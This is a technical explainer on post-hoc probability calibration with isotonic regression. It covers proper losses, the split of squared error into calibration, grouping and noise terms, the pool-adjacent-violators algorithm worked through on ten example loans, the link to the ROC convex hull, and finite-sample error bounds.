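# Calibrating classifier scores with isotonic regression, and the limits set by a wrong link function

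## Scores, probabilities and calibration

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, positive and negative. Many classifiers also give a probability, such as an 80% chance that a borrower will default on a loan. A classifier is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the event happens. Trained models are often poorly calibrated, and a common fix is to fit a correction to their outputs without changing the model. Isotonic regression is one such correction. It finds the non-decreasing function from outputs to probabilities that best fits a set of labelled examples. How much it helps depends on the type of error the model makes.

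Logistic regression is the standard example of a classifier that gives probabilities. Suppose a bank uses it to predict default. The model multiplies each feature of an applicant (income, debt, missed payments) by a weight learned from past loans, and adds up the products. The sum is the score, s(x), where x stands for the applicant's features. A score can be any real number, so a further step has to turn it into a probability. Logistic regression uses the logistic sigmoid for this:

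f(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The link function f is an increasing function that turns a score into a probability. An applicant with a score of 1.39 gets a probability of f(1.39) = 0.8, and an applicant with a score of 0 gets 0.5. Other classifiers, such as support vector machines, also produce scores but don't come with a link function.

The bank wants to know the true probability η(x) that an applicant with features x has the positive label, which here means default. This is the share who would default in a very large pool of applicants with exactly those features. The bank cannot observe η(x); it sees only one label y per applicant, 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Logistic regression assumes that η(x) is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the features. This assumption can fail because η(x) does not depend on a single weighted sum, or because it does but through a curve of a different shape.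 In the second case, the model has a misspecified link.

In this report, "link" means the function from scores to probabilities, as it does in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012). Statisticians use the word for the inverse, which takes a probability back to a score. For logistic regression the inverse is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which takes 0.8 back to 1.39. *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (Kakade, Kanade and colleagues, 2011) uses the statisticians' convention and calls the function from scores to probabilities a transfer function. Other papers call it an activation function.

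### Calibration and ranking

The predicted probability is p(x) = f(s(x)). A classifier is calibrated if, for every value a that it outputs, the fraction of positives among inputs with p(x) = a equals a. If the bank's model gives 0.8 to 1,000 applicants, about 800 of them should default. If only 650 do, the model is overconfident at that value. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gap between prediction and observed frequency over all predictions, though estimating it from finite data is a separate problem.

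Calibration is defined over groups of inputs, so it does not guarantee that a score is accurate for each individual. In *Beyond calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux give the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one half in which everybody has cancer and another half in which only 20% do, and 0.6 would then be badly wrong for each person in it.

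A classifier can be calibrated and still be useless. If 10% of all loans default and a model gives 0.1 to every applicant, 10% of the applicants with a prediction of 0.1 default. The model is calibrated, but its predictions do not separate good borrowers from bad ones. Predicting the base rate (the overall share of positives) is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a large benchmark of calibration methods.

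Ranking measures detect that failure. The most common is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties usually counted as half. When every applicant has the same score, all pairs tie and the AUC is 0.5, no better than random guessing. But the AUC can't detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every probability from a calibrated model, so that 0.8 becomes 0.4, ruins the calibration but leaves the AUC unchanged. Similarly, if the scores are held fixed, replacing one strictly increasing link with another doesn't change the AUC.

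### Squared error, log loss and proper losses

A loss measures how bad a predicted probability was once the label is known. For a predicted probability p and a label y of 0 or 1, squared error is (p − y)², and its average over examples is the Brier score. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. If a model predicts a 0.8 probability of default and the applicant defaults, squared error is 0.04 and log loss is 0.22. If the applicant repays, they are 0.64 and 1.61. Squared error never exceeds 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the label that occurred approaches 0. Berta and colleagues chose squared error as the main metric in *CalArena* because it is bounded.

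Both are proper losses. Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports p. A loss is proper if the expected loss is smallest at p = q, whatever q is, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For squared error a line of algebra is enough:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an event has true probability q and a forecaster reports p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. With q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 for a report of 0.8 and 0.1825 for a report of 0.95. Absolute error, |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, is not proper, because a forecaster can lower the expected loss by exaggerating. With the same q, the expected absolute error is 0.32 for a report of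 0.8 but only 0.2 for a report of 1.

The original concern was to prevent this kind of gaming. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950, and John McCarthy first stated the general property clearly in 1956. Some papers reverse the sign. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper score as a reward that the forecaster maximises by being honest, which is equivalent.

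Minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a logistic regression. The hinge loss used to train support vector machines, unlike log loss, does not correspond to a proper loss, and Menon and colleagues give this as the reason why the machines' outputs are not meaningful probabilities. Proper losses agree on the ideal forecast, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two of them may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

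A proper loss measures calibration and discrimination (the ability to tell positives from negatives) in a single number, so a fall in squared error does not show that calibration has improved. *Probability calibration*, a guide page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, notes that a model with a lower Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities) may be worse calibrated than another but discriminate much better. Seeing what a correction to the scores can achieve requires splitting the loss into its components.

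### The three parts of squared error

The identity above does most of the work. Put the true probability η(x) in place of q and average over all inputs, writing E for the average:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

The term E[(p − η)²] is the excess squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. The term E[η(1 − η)] is label noise. It remains even when every prediction equals η, because a loan with a 60% chance of default either defaults or does not.

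Now collect all the inputs that share a score. They share a prediction p as well. Let c be the average of η over this group, which is also the fraction of the group that is positive. Inside the group p and c are constants and η scatters around c, so the average of (p − η)² is (p − c)² plus the variance of η. Averaging over all the groups gives the full split:

E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

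The three terms on the right are, in order, the calibration error, the grouping loss and the label noise. The grouping loss arises when inputs with different true probabilities get the same score, and it is zero only if the score alone determines η. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a general decomposition for every proper loss, which includes this one for squared error as a special case. Under log loss, the squared distances become Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another.

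For example, two equally common groups of patients have true probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 of having a disease, and a model gives every patient a score of 0.95. Across both groups, 75% of patients have the disease, so c = 0.75.

| Part | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04 | 0.225 |
| Grouping loss | average of (0.75 − 0.6)² and (0.75 − 0.9)² = 0.0225 | 0.063 |
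| Label noise | average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.165 | 0.499 |
| Total | 0.2275 | 0.787 |

Most of the loss here is noise, which is common and makes raw Brier scores hard to interpret. Even a perfect model of these patients would score 0.165, so 0.2275 is better than it looks. How much of the loss is noise depends on the features. If they included a blood test that separated the sick from the healthy within each group, a better model could remove some of the 0.165.

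### What a map of the score can change

Post-hoc calibration tries to remove calibration error after training, without changing the classifier. A practitioner runs the classifier on a set of labelled examples and fits a calibration map, a function g that replaces each score with a corrected probability. These examples should form a separate calibration set that the classifier has never trained on. A classifier does better on its training data than on new data, so its scores there separate positives from negatives too cleanly, and a map fitted to them, according to scikit-learn, pushes probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should. In the extreme case, the model has memorised its training labels, so every positive in the training data scores above every negative, and a flexible map outputs only 0 or 1. When data are scarce, the practitioner can use cross-validation instead, training on part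 of the data, scoring the rest, and rotating until every example has a score from a model that was not trained on it.

In the patient example, the best calibration map sends 0.95 to 0.75, which removes the calibration error of 0.04 and lowers the squared error from 0.2275 to 0.1875. The remaining 0.1875 is the refinement error, the loss that remains after the best calibration map, and it consists of the grouping loss and the label noise. No function of the score can reduce it, because a function assigns a single value to 0.95 and the two groups have different probabilities.

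*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any proper loss, the refinement error equals the smallest expected loss that any map of the classifier's output can reach, and that replacing each output by its observed frequency c reaches it. Post-processing therefore cannot reduce refinement error. A map g followed by a further map h is itself a map of the original output, so any expected loss that can be reached after applying g can also be reached from the original output.

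Recalibration can raise refinement error. A one-to-one map leaves it unchanged because the map can be undone, but a map that merges different scores may lose information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a population in which half the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. A classifier that gives the two halves different scores has a refinement error of 0.09, all of it from label noise. Mapping every score to 0.5 gives perfect calibration but adds a grouping loss of 0.16, which raises the refinement error to 0.25. Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring scores and raise refinement error, though usually by much less.

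Calibration error is also easier to estimate than grouping loss. Labels are enough to estimate c, which is the frequency of positives at a given score, but the grouping loss depends on η, which nobody observes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues get a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing the inputs that share a score into regions of feature space and comparing the frequency of positives across regions. If the inputs with a score of 0.7 split into one region with 60% positives and another with 80%, there must be grouping loss. They used this method to find grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

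The harm done by the leftover error depends on the decision. Suppose the disease is mild and its treatment harsh, so that treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 0.8 and leaving a sick one untreated incurs a loss of 0.2. Treatment is then the better choice only above a probability of 0.8. With the raw prediction of 0.95, a doctor treats everybody, and the average loss per patient is 0.20. With the recalibrated 0.75, the doctor treats nobody, and the average loss is 0.15. A doctor who knew the true probabilities would treat only the group at 0.9, for an average loss of 0.10. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating and then applying the right threshold gives the best decisions available from the model's output alone. Reducing the loss from 0.15 to 0.10 requires going back to the patients' features, for instance by retraining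 the model.

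## How isotonic regression fits a calibration map

The best calibration map replaces each score with the frequency of positives among inputs with that score. A calibration set rarely shows this frequency, because most classifiers give nearly every input a different score, and the frequency at a score that occurs once is either 0 or 1. Without any restriction, the map that fits best gives each example its own label as its probability, so it has zero squared error on the calibration set but is useless for new inputs. Isotonic regression adds the single restriction that a higher score never gets a lower probability.

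Suppose the calibration set has n examples in order of score, with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Isotonic regression finds the fitted values g₁, …, gₙ that minimise

[(y₁ − g₁)² + (y₂ − g₂)² + … + (yₙ − gₙ)²] / n, subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ

Examples with the same score must also get the same fitted value. Apart from that, the fitted values depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same if the bank first turns its scores into probabilities with the logistic sigmoid or any other strictly increasing link.

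Isotonic regression assumes that inputs with higher scores are, on average, more likely to be positive. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, advise against using it as a predictor on its own, because it needs a single input that already ranks the cases correctly. A neural network or boosted trees can supply that ranking, and isotonic regression then corrects the probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan (2002), in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates*, introduced this use and applied it to support vector machines, naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees.

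### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard algorithm is pool adjacent violators (PAV). It starts with each label as its own fitted value and searches for violators, which are neighbours where the higher score has the lower value. It replaces both values with their average and repeats this until no violators remain. Examples that share an average form a block. When two blocks merge, the new value is the average over all the examples in both.

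Suppose the bank has a calibration set of ten past loans, five of which defaulted (label 1). The table shows the four mergers PAV makes, from left to right in order of score.

| Score | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merger 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
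| Merger 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Merger 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Merger 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The third loan defaulted and the fourth did not, so PAV gives both 1/2. That is higher than the fifth loan's value of 0, so PAV merges all three at 1/3. Likewise, it merges the seventh and eighth loans at 1/2, then merges them with the sixth at 2/3. The order of the mergers does not affect the result.

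In the block at 1/3, the two repaid loans each add (1/3)² to the squared error and the default adds (2/3)², for a total of 2/3. The block at 2/3 also adds 2/3 and the other loans add nothing, so the mean squared error over the ten loans is 0.133. Applying the logistic sigmoid to the same scores gives 0.181, and predicting the base rate of 0.5 for every loan gives 0.25.

Pooling works because the best non-decreasing fit must give two violators the same value. Suppose a fit gave the third loan (label 1) a lower value than the fourth (label 0). Raising the third value until it met the fourth would reduce the squared error and keep the values in order, so this fit could not be the best one. Once the two loans share a value v, their combined squared error is

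(1 − v)² + v² = 2(v − 1/2)² + 1/2

Apart from the constant, this is the error of a single example with label 1/2 and double weight, so the argument carries over to blocks. Suppose block A comes just before block B and has a higher mean. If a fit gave A a lower value than B, either A's value would be below A's mean or B's value would be above B's mean. Moving that value towards its mean would reduce the error without breaking the order. When no violators remain, each block takes its mean as its value. That is the best value for the block even without the restriction, so no other non-decreasing fit can do better.

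There is also a closed formula for the fitted value of example t:

gₜ = max over i ≤ t of [ min over j ≥ t of the mean of yᵢ, …, yⱼ ]

For the fourth loan, the formula uses runs of consecutive loans that include it. The lowest mean is 1/5 among runs that start at the first loan, 1/4 among those that start at the second, 1/3 at the third and 0 at the fourth. The largest of these is 1/3, the same value that PAV finds. Taking the minimum and the maximum in the opposite order gives the same answer.

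PAV is much faster than evaluating this formula directly. Each merge reduces the number of blocks by one, so n examples need at most n − 1 merges, and a good implementation takes time proportional to n once the examples are sorted by score. For large calibration sets, sorting takes longer than fitting the map.

The algorithm is much older than its use on classifiers. Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, considered an experimenter who runs several trials at each of several settings and knows the order of the success probabilities in advance, but not their values. Their examples came from bio-assay, which measures the strength of a substance by its effect on living things, and from tests of proximity fuzes. They showed that pooling the observed success rates gives the maximum likelihood estimates. PAV treats tied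 scores like repeated trials at one setting. If four applicants have the same score and one defaults, PAV starts with them as a single block with value 1/4 and weight 4.

### Why calibration error is zero on the fitting data

Each fitted value is the mean label of its block. This is true at the start, when each block is a single example and its value is that example's label. It stays true when two blocks merge, because the new value is the average of the two block means, weighted by size, which is the mean label of the combined block.

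Isotonic regression therefore has a calibration error of exactly zero on the data used to fit it. The examples that receive a fitted value a are those in one block, or in neighbouring blocks with equal means, and a fraction a of them are positive. For example, one of the three loans with a fitted value of 1/3 defaulted. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2024) prove this formally in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*. All of the remaining squared error on the calibration set is refinement error, which is the average of c(1 − c) over the examples, where c is the fraction of positives in each example's block. The six loans in the two middle blocks contribute 2/9 each, which again gives 0.133.

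Zero calibration error on the fitting data is a weak guarantee. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that any procedure that sorts examples into bins achieves it exactly when it gives each bin its mean label. A regression tree does this, and so does a map that gives every applicant the base rate. Zero error on the fitting data also does not guarantee calibration on new data, where the frequencies will differ from those in the calibration set.

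Isotonic regression chooses its bins from the data, so nobody has to set the number of bins. The usual way to check calibration is a reliability diagram, which divides the predictions into bins and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the prediction. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, studied 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, and found that using 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins for one forecasting method produced very different diagrams. They propose using the isotonic blocks as bins instead. For a forecast based on an ensemble of 52 weather simulations, PAV put the forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52 in one block, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and those between 21/52 and 42/52 in another, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

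Isotonic regression is also optimal by a measure that does not involve a loss function. Each run of consecutive examples has a gap between its number of positives and the sum of its fitted values. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove that no non-decreasing map can make the largest such gap smaller than isotonic regression does. On the ten loans, the largest gap is 2/3 of a default for isotonic regression and 0.82 for the sigmoid.

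### One fit for every proper loss

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing map that minimises squared error, and its fitted values also minimise log loss and every other proper loss among such maps. Ayer and colleagues had in effect proved this for log loss, since minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood. Later proofs covered other convex losses. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2013) extended the result to proper losses that are not convex.

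The proof that pooling works needs only one fact about the loss: moving a block's value towards its mean label never makes the total loss larger. Consider a block in which a fraction r of the examples are positive. Its average loss at a common value q is the expected loss from reporting q for an event of probability r, and for a proper loss that is smallest at q = r. Brümmer and du Preez show that it also falls steadily, or at least never rises, as q approaches r from either side. They write a proper loss in terms of a weight ρ(t) ≥ 0 on each probability t between 0 and 1. When the report rises from q to q′, the expected loss changes by

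∫ (t − r) ρ(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, taken from q to q′

The factor t − r is negative when t is below r and positive when t is above it, so the loss decreases as t rises to r and increases after that. Choosing ρ(t) = 6t(1 − t) gives three times the squared error, and ρ(t) = 1 gives log loss. The argument about violators holds for any such weight.

If all the weight is on a single value of t, the loss is the cost of decisions at one threshold, which is proper but not convex. Suppose the bank loses 0.8 when it lends to someone who defaults and 0.2 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. It should refuse an applicant when the probability of default exceeds 0.2. The sigmoid gives the third loan a probability of 0.18, so the bank would grant it and lose 0.8. Isotonic regression gives that loan 1/3, so the bank would refuse it. With either map, the bank would refuse the same three loans that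 were repaid.

| Average loss on the ten loans | Logistic sigmoid | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.181 | 0.133 |
| Log loss | 0.539 | 0.382 |
| Cost of lending decisions | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Platt scaling fits a sigmoid to the scores. Because the sigmoid is non-decreasing, it can never beat isotonic regression on any proper loss on the fitting data. Gao and colleagues prove a corresponding result for decisions, that at any threshold the calibrated scores give no higher decision loss on the fitting data than the original ones. A bank can therefore fit the map once, before it knows its costs. Parametric maps such as Platt scaling lack this property, because minimising squared error and minimising log loss generally give different curves.

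The result also makes isotonic regression useful as a measuring tool. Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration as the drop in average loss when PAV values replace the original forecasts. This drop is never negative for a proper loss. In Niamey, the raw ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always predicting the overall frequency of rain. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.200, so the forecast contained useful information about which days would be wet. The map was fitted and scored on the same 86 days, so its score on new days would probably be higher. In speaker recognition, Brümmer and du Preez deploy smooth parametric maps and compare them with the PAV fit on the evaluation data, since no non-decreasing map can do better there.

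### The convex hull of the ROC curve

If the bank refuses every applicant whose score is at or above some cut-off, lowering the cut-off makes it refuse more future defaulters but also more good borrowers. The ROC curve plots the share of defaulters refused (the true positive rate) against the share of good borrowers refused (the false positive rate) for every cut-off. The area under the curve is the AUC.

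Some cut-offs are poor choices on the calibration data. With a cut-off of 1.5, the lender refuses two of the five defaulters and one of the five good borrowers, but lowering it to 0.5 catches four defaulters and still refuses only one good borrower. These cut-offs give the ROC points (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The convex hull of the ROC curve is the lowest curve that lies on or above every point of the ROC curve and never gets steeper from left to right. For the ten loans, its corners are (0, 0), (0, 0.4), (0.2, 0.8), (0.6, 1) and (1, 1).

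These corners are also the points the bank can reach with the isotonic fitted values. Refusing only the loans at 1 gives (0, 0.4), adding those at 2/3 gives (0.2, 0.8), and adding those at 1/3 gives (0.6, 1). The fit has removed the cut-offs inside the blocks, including the poor one at 1.5. Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that the ROC curve of the fitted values is always the convex hull of the original one. Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, gave a direct proof of this, with radiologists' ratings of images in mind.

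The proof by Berta, Bach and Jordan starts from a different graph. Go through the loans from the lowest score to the highest, and plot the number of defaults so far against the number of loans so far. Then join the points from below with the highest convex curve that never rises above any of them. The slopes of this curve are the isotonic fitted values. For the ten loans it passes through (0, 0), (2, 0), (5, 1), (8, 3) and (10, 5), with slopes 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After i loans with Sᵢ defaults among them, a cut-off just above the i-th loan gives

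true positive rate = 1 − Sᵢ / P and false positive rate = 1 − (i − Sᵢ) / N

where P is the total number of defaults and N the total number of repaid loans. Both rates are linear in i and Sᵢ, so straight lines stay straight, and the lower boundary of the one graph becomes the upper boundary of the other.

The hull never lies below the original curve, so isotonic regression cannot lower the AUC on the calibration set. For the ten loans, it raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88 by replacing wrongly ordered pairs with ties, which count as half. If the original curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, the fit leaves it unchanged. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that machine learning papers usually call such curves convex, while psychological and biomedical papers call them proper, a usage unrelated to proper losses.

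A decision-maker can reach any point on a straight edge of the hull by choosing at random between the cut-offs at its two ends, as Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. If the bank used a cut-off of 0.5 for a randomly chosen half of its applicants and 2.0 for the rest, it would expect to refuse 60% of defaulters and 10% of good borrowers, which is halfway along the edge. Mixing cut-offs this way does not trace a straight line on a precision–recall curve, which plots the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted against the share of defaulters refused. Pic and colleagues therefore recommend computing that curve from the PAV values instead of drawing a hull around it.

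The slope of each edge is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common scores in that block are among defaulters than among borrowers who repaid. The block at 2/3 contains two of the five defaults and one of the five repaid loans, so its ratio is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Brümmer and du Preez prove that weighting positives and negatives differently does not change these ratios. If defaulters made up only 10% of applicants, and each class kept the same distribution of scores, the odds of default in this block would be 2 × 1/9, a probability of about 18%.

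### New scores and ties

PAV assigns values only to the scores in the calibration set, and a new applicant's score is usually not among them. Any non-decreasing curve through the fitted points has the same error on the calibration set, so the data do not determine which curve to use. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel use a step function, which keeps each fitted value until the next calibration score. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw straight lines between neighbouring fitted points. For an applicant with a score of 0, halfway between −0.5 and 0.5, the step function gives 1/3 and the straight line gives 1/2. Larger calibration sets usually have smaller gaps between scores, so the choice matters less.

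Scores outside the fitted range need a separate rule. By default, pycalib's *IsotonicRegression*, a Python implementation, clips them, giving them the value at the nearest end of the range. An applicant with a score of −4 would get the value at −2.5, which is exactly 0. The lowest fitted value is always 0 if the lowest-scoring example is negative, and the highest is always 1 if the highest-scoring example is positive, however few examples support them. If even one applicant with a predicted probability of 0 defaults, the log loss is infinite.

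The fitted map is flat within a block, so it gives different scores the same probability. This cannot lower the AUC on the calibration set, but it may lower it on new data. Suppose the true default rates at scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, and that equal numbers of new applicants have each score. The fitted value of 2/3 is the correct average for this block, but the fit gives all these applicants tied scores, which lowers the AUC among them from 0.575 to 0.5. A scikit-learn user reported this effect as a bug, in an issue reproduced in Lightrun's *Isotonic calibration changes rank-based test metrics values*. The user compared the AUC on test data before and after calibration, and noted that sigmoid calibration avoids the problem because a sigmoid is strictly increasing.

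Ties are easy to avoid when ranking matters. Brümmer and du Preez suggest adding a tiny, strictly increasing function to the fitted map. This restores the original order of the scores and the original AUC, while changing the probabilities arbitrarily little. The bank could also rank applicants by the raw score and use the fitted probability to decide whom to refuse.

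## Errors from limited or unrepresentative calibration data

Isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the data it is fitted to, but this does not carry over to new inputs, because each block mean is an average over a limited sample and would differ in another sample. More calibration data reduce the error on new inputs slowly, and only if they resemble the inputs the classifier will later receive.

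### Ends, flat stretches and gaps

The log loss is infinite if even one applicant with a fitted probability of 0 defaults, and this is common. The map gives 0 to every score below that of the lowest-scoring default in the calibration set. Suppose the bank fits a step function on 1,000 loans and applies it to 1,000 new applicants from the same population. If no scores tie, the lowest-scoring default among all 2,000 is equally likely to be in either group. If it is among the new applicants, its fitted probability is 0. The chance of an infinite log loss is therefore at least 50%, however good the classifier is. With 100,000 calibration loans and 1,000 new applicants, it is still about 1%. One such default adds only 0.001 to the Brier score over 1,000 applicants.

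The top end has the same problem. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, fitted isotonic regression to 683 Swedish motorcycle insurance claims, using claim amounts instead of 0/1 labels. The highest of the 23 fitted values was based on a single claim, so they merged the top two blocks by hand. Clipping probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 also keeps log loss finite, but the limits are arbitrary.

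Chance can make the fitted curve flat where the true rates differ. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have neighbouring scores and true default rates of 5% and 6%. If the calibration set contains more defaults from the 5% group, PAV merges at least part of the two groups. The probability of this reversal is about 27% with 400 loans in each group and about 2.5% with 4,000 in each.

A step function and straight-line interpolation give different results only for new scores that fall in the gap between two blocks. The ten loans in the earlier example leave eleven gaps, counting the two ends, and three of them separate blocks, so the choice affects roughly 27% of new applicants. With 1,000 loans in ten blocks, it affects about 1%. Wüthrich and Ziegel suggest a third rule for predictions, the average of the two neighbouring fitted values, and keep the step function for explaining prices.

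### How many values the fit can take

The ten loans produced four fitted values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The number of values matters because each is a separate average that has to be estimated from the data. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) worked out the largest number possible for any calibration set with 0/1 labels in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*.

Every fitted value is a fraction a/b, where b is the size of the block and a is the number of positives in it. Each block has a different value, so the number of values is largest when the blocks use the fractions that need the fewest examples. The values 0 and 1 need one example each, 1/2 needs two, 1/3 and 2/3 need three each, and 1/4 and 3/4 need four each. Ten examples can give at most five values (0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which use 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 examples), and eighteen can give seven. The maximum is reached when the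 positives come first within each block, as in 1, 0, 0, because PAV then pools exactly that block.

The rest is counting. There are about 3K²/π² fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, with denominators up to K, and a calibration set needs about 2K³/π² examples to produce all of them. Setting the number of examples equal to n and solving for K gives the largest number of fitted values, k:

k ≈ 3 / (4π²)^(1/3) × n^(2/3) ≈ 0.88 n^(2/3)

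For n = 1,000, the formula gives 88 distinct fitted values, and the exact maximum is 89. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) gave the previous bound, 3n^(2/3), which is 300 values. Both results hold for every possible sequence of labels, without assumptions about the source of the data, but they require the labels to be 0 or 1. Continuous labels that already rise with the score need no pooling, so the fit can take n different values.

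### From the number of values to the calibration error

Let Pⱼ be the share of new inputs that fall in block j, aⱼ the fitted value there, and μⱼ the true frequency of positives. The ECE of the fitted map is

ECE = P₁|a₁ − μ₁| + … + Pₖ|aₖ − μₖ|

Block j contains about nPⱼ calibration examples, so its mean is off by something like 1/√(nPⱼ), and its term in the sum is about √(Pⱼ/n). PAV chooses the blocks after seeing the labels, which tends to make the error larger than in blocks fixed in advance. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues deal with this by bounding the error over all possible intervals of scores at once, at the price of a factor √(log n). Because the shares Pⱼ add up to 1, the sum of their square roots is at most √k. Up to a constant, then,

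ECE ≤ √(k log n / n)

Substituting the largest possible k, which is of order n^(2/3), bounds the ECE at order n^(−1/6) √(log n). This is the first such guarantee for isotonic regression that needs no assumption about how the true frequency depends on the score. It requires only 0/1 labels and independent examples from the same population as the new inputs.

The bound shrinks very slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data, and the logarithm raises that further. The constants are also large. At 95% confidence, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible ECE, until the calibration set has more than a billion examples. A bank can get a tighter bound by counting the values in its own fit, since the argument holds for the actual k as well as for the worst case. With a million examples and 100 fitted values, the bound is about 0.30.

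In practice the error is probably much smaller than the bound. Suppose the true frequency rises steadily with the score, and consider a block of m examples. The block's mean has a sampling error of about 1/√m. The block covers a fraction m/n of the inputs, so the true frequency changes across it by an amount proportional to m/n. A larger block reduces the first error but increases the second. The two balance when m is about n^(2/3), and both are then of order n^(−1/3). For n = 1,000 this suggests about ten blocks of 100 examples, far fewer than the 89 blocks possible in the worst case. Simulations by Rossellini, Barber and colleagues also suggest that the number of blocks is of order n^(1/3) for ordinary random data.

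The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows means anything.

| Calibration examples | Largest number of fitted values | n^(−1/6), no assumption | n^(−1/3), increasing true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | about 350 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 64,000 | about 1,400 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | about 8,800 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The faster rate, n^(−1/3), halves the error with eight times the data. *UCCI* (2026), a paper on routing queries between language models, derives it briefly from the classical result that the average squared distance between the fitted map and an increasing true map is of order n^(−2/3). The ECE is at most the average absolute distance, which is at most the square root of the average squared distance. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues credit Van der Laan and colleagues (2023) with the same rate under a weaker condition,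 which allows the true frequency to go up and down with the score as long as the total movement is limited.

*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses isotonic regression to estimate the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. If each score is an increasing function of the true probability, the error of the estimate is of order n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. If the scores also contain random noise, the bound gains a term that is proportional to the size of the noise and does not shrink as n grows. This term remains because the noise puts some inputs in the wrong order, and isotonic regression cannot reorder them.

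### Why ECE is hard to measure

The guarantee for isotonic regression depends on its flat stretches. Platt scaling gives every score its own probability, so no comparable guarantee is possible for it. If half the loans at every score default and a fitted sigmoid predicts between 0.49 and 0.51, the ECE is below 0.01. But if all loans with the same score have the same outcome, and defaults and repayments are scattered at random along the scale, each of those predictions is off by about 0.5, so the ECE is about 0.5. If no score occurs twice, the calibration data look the same in both cases, so no method can tell them apart.

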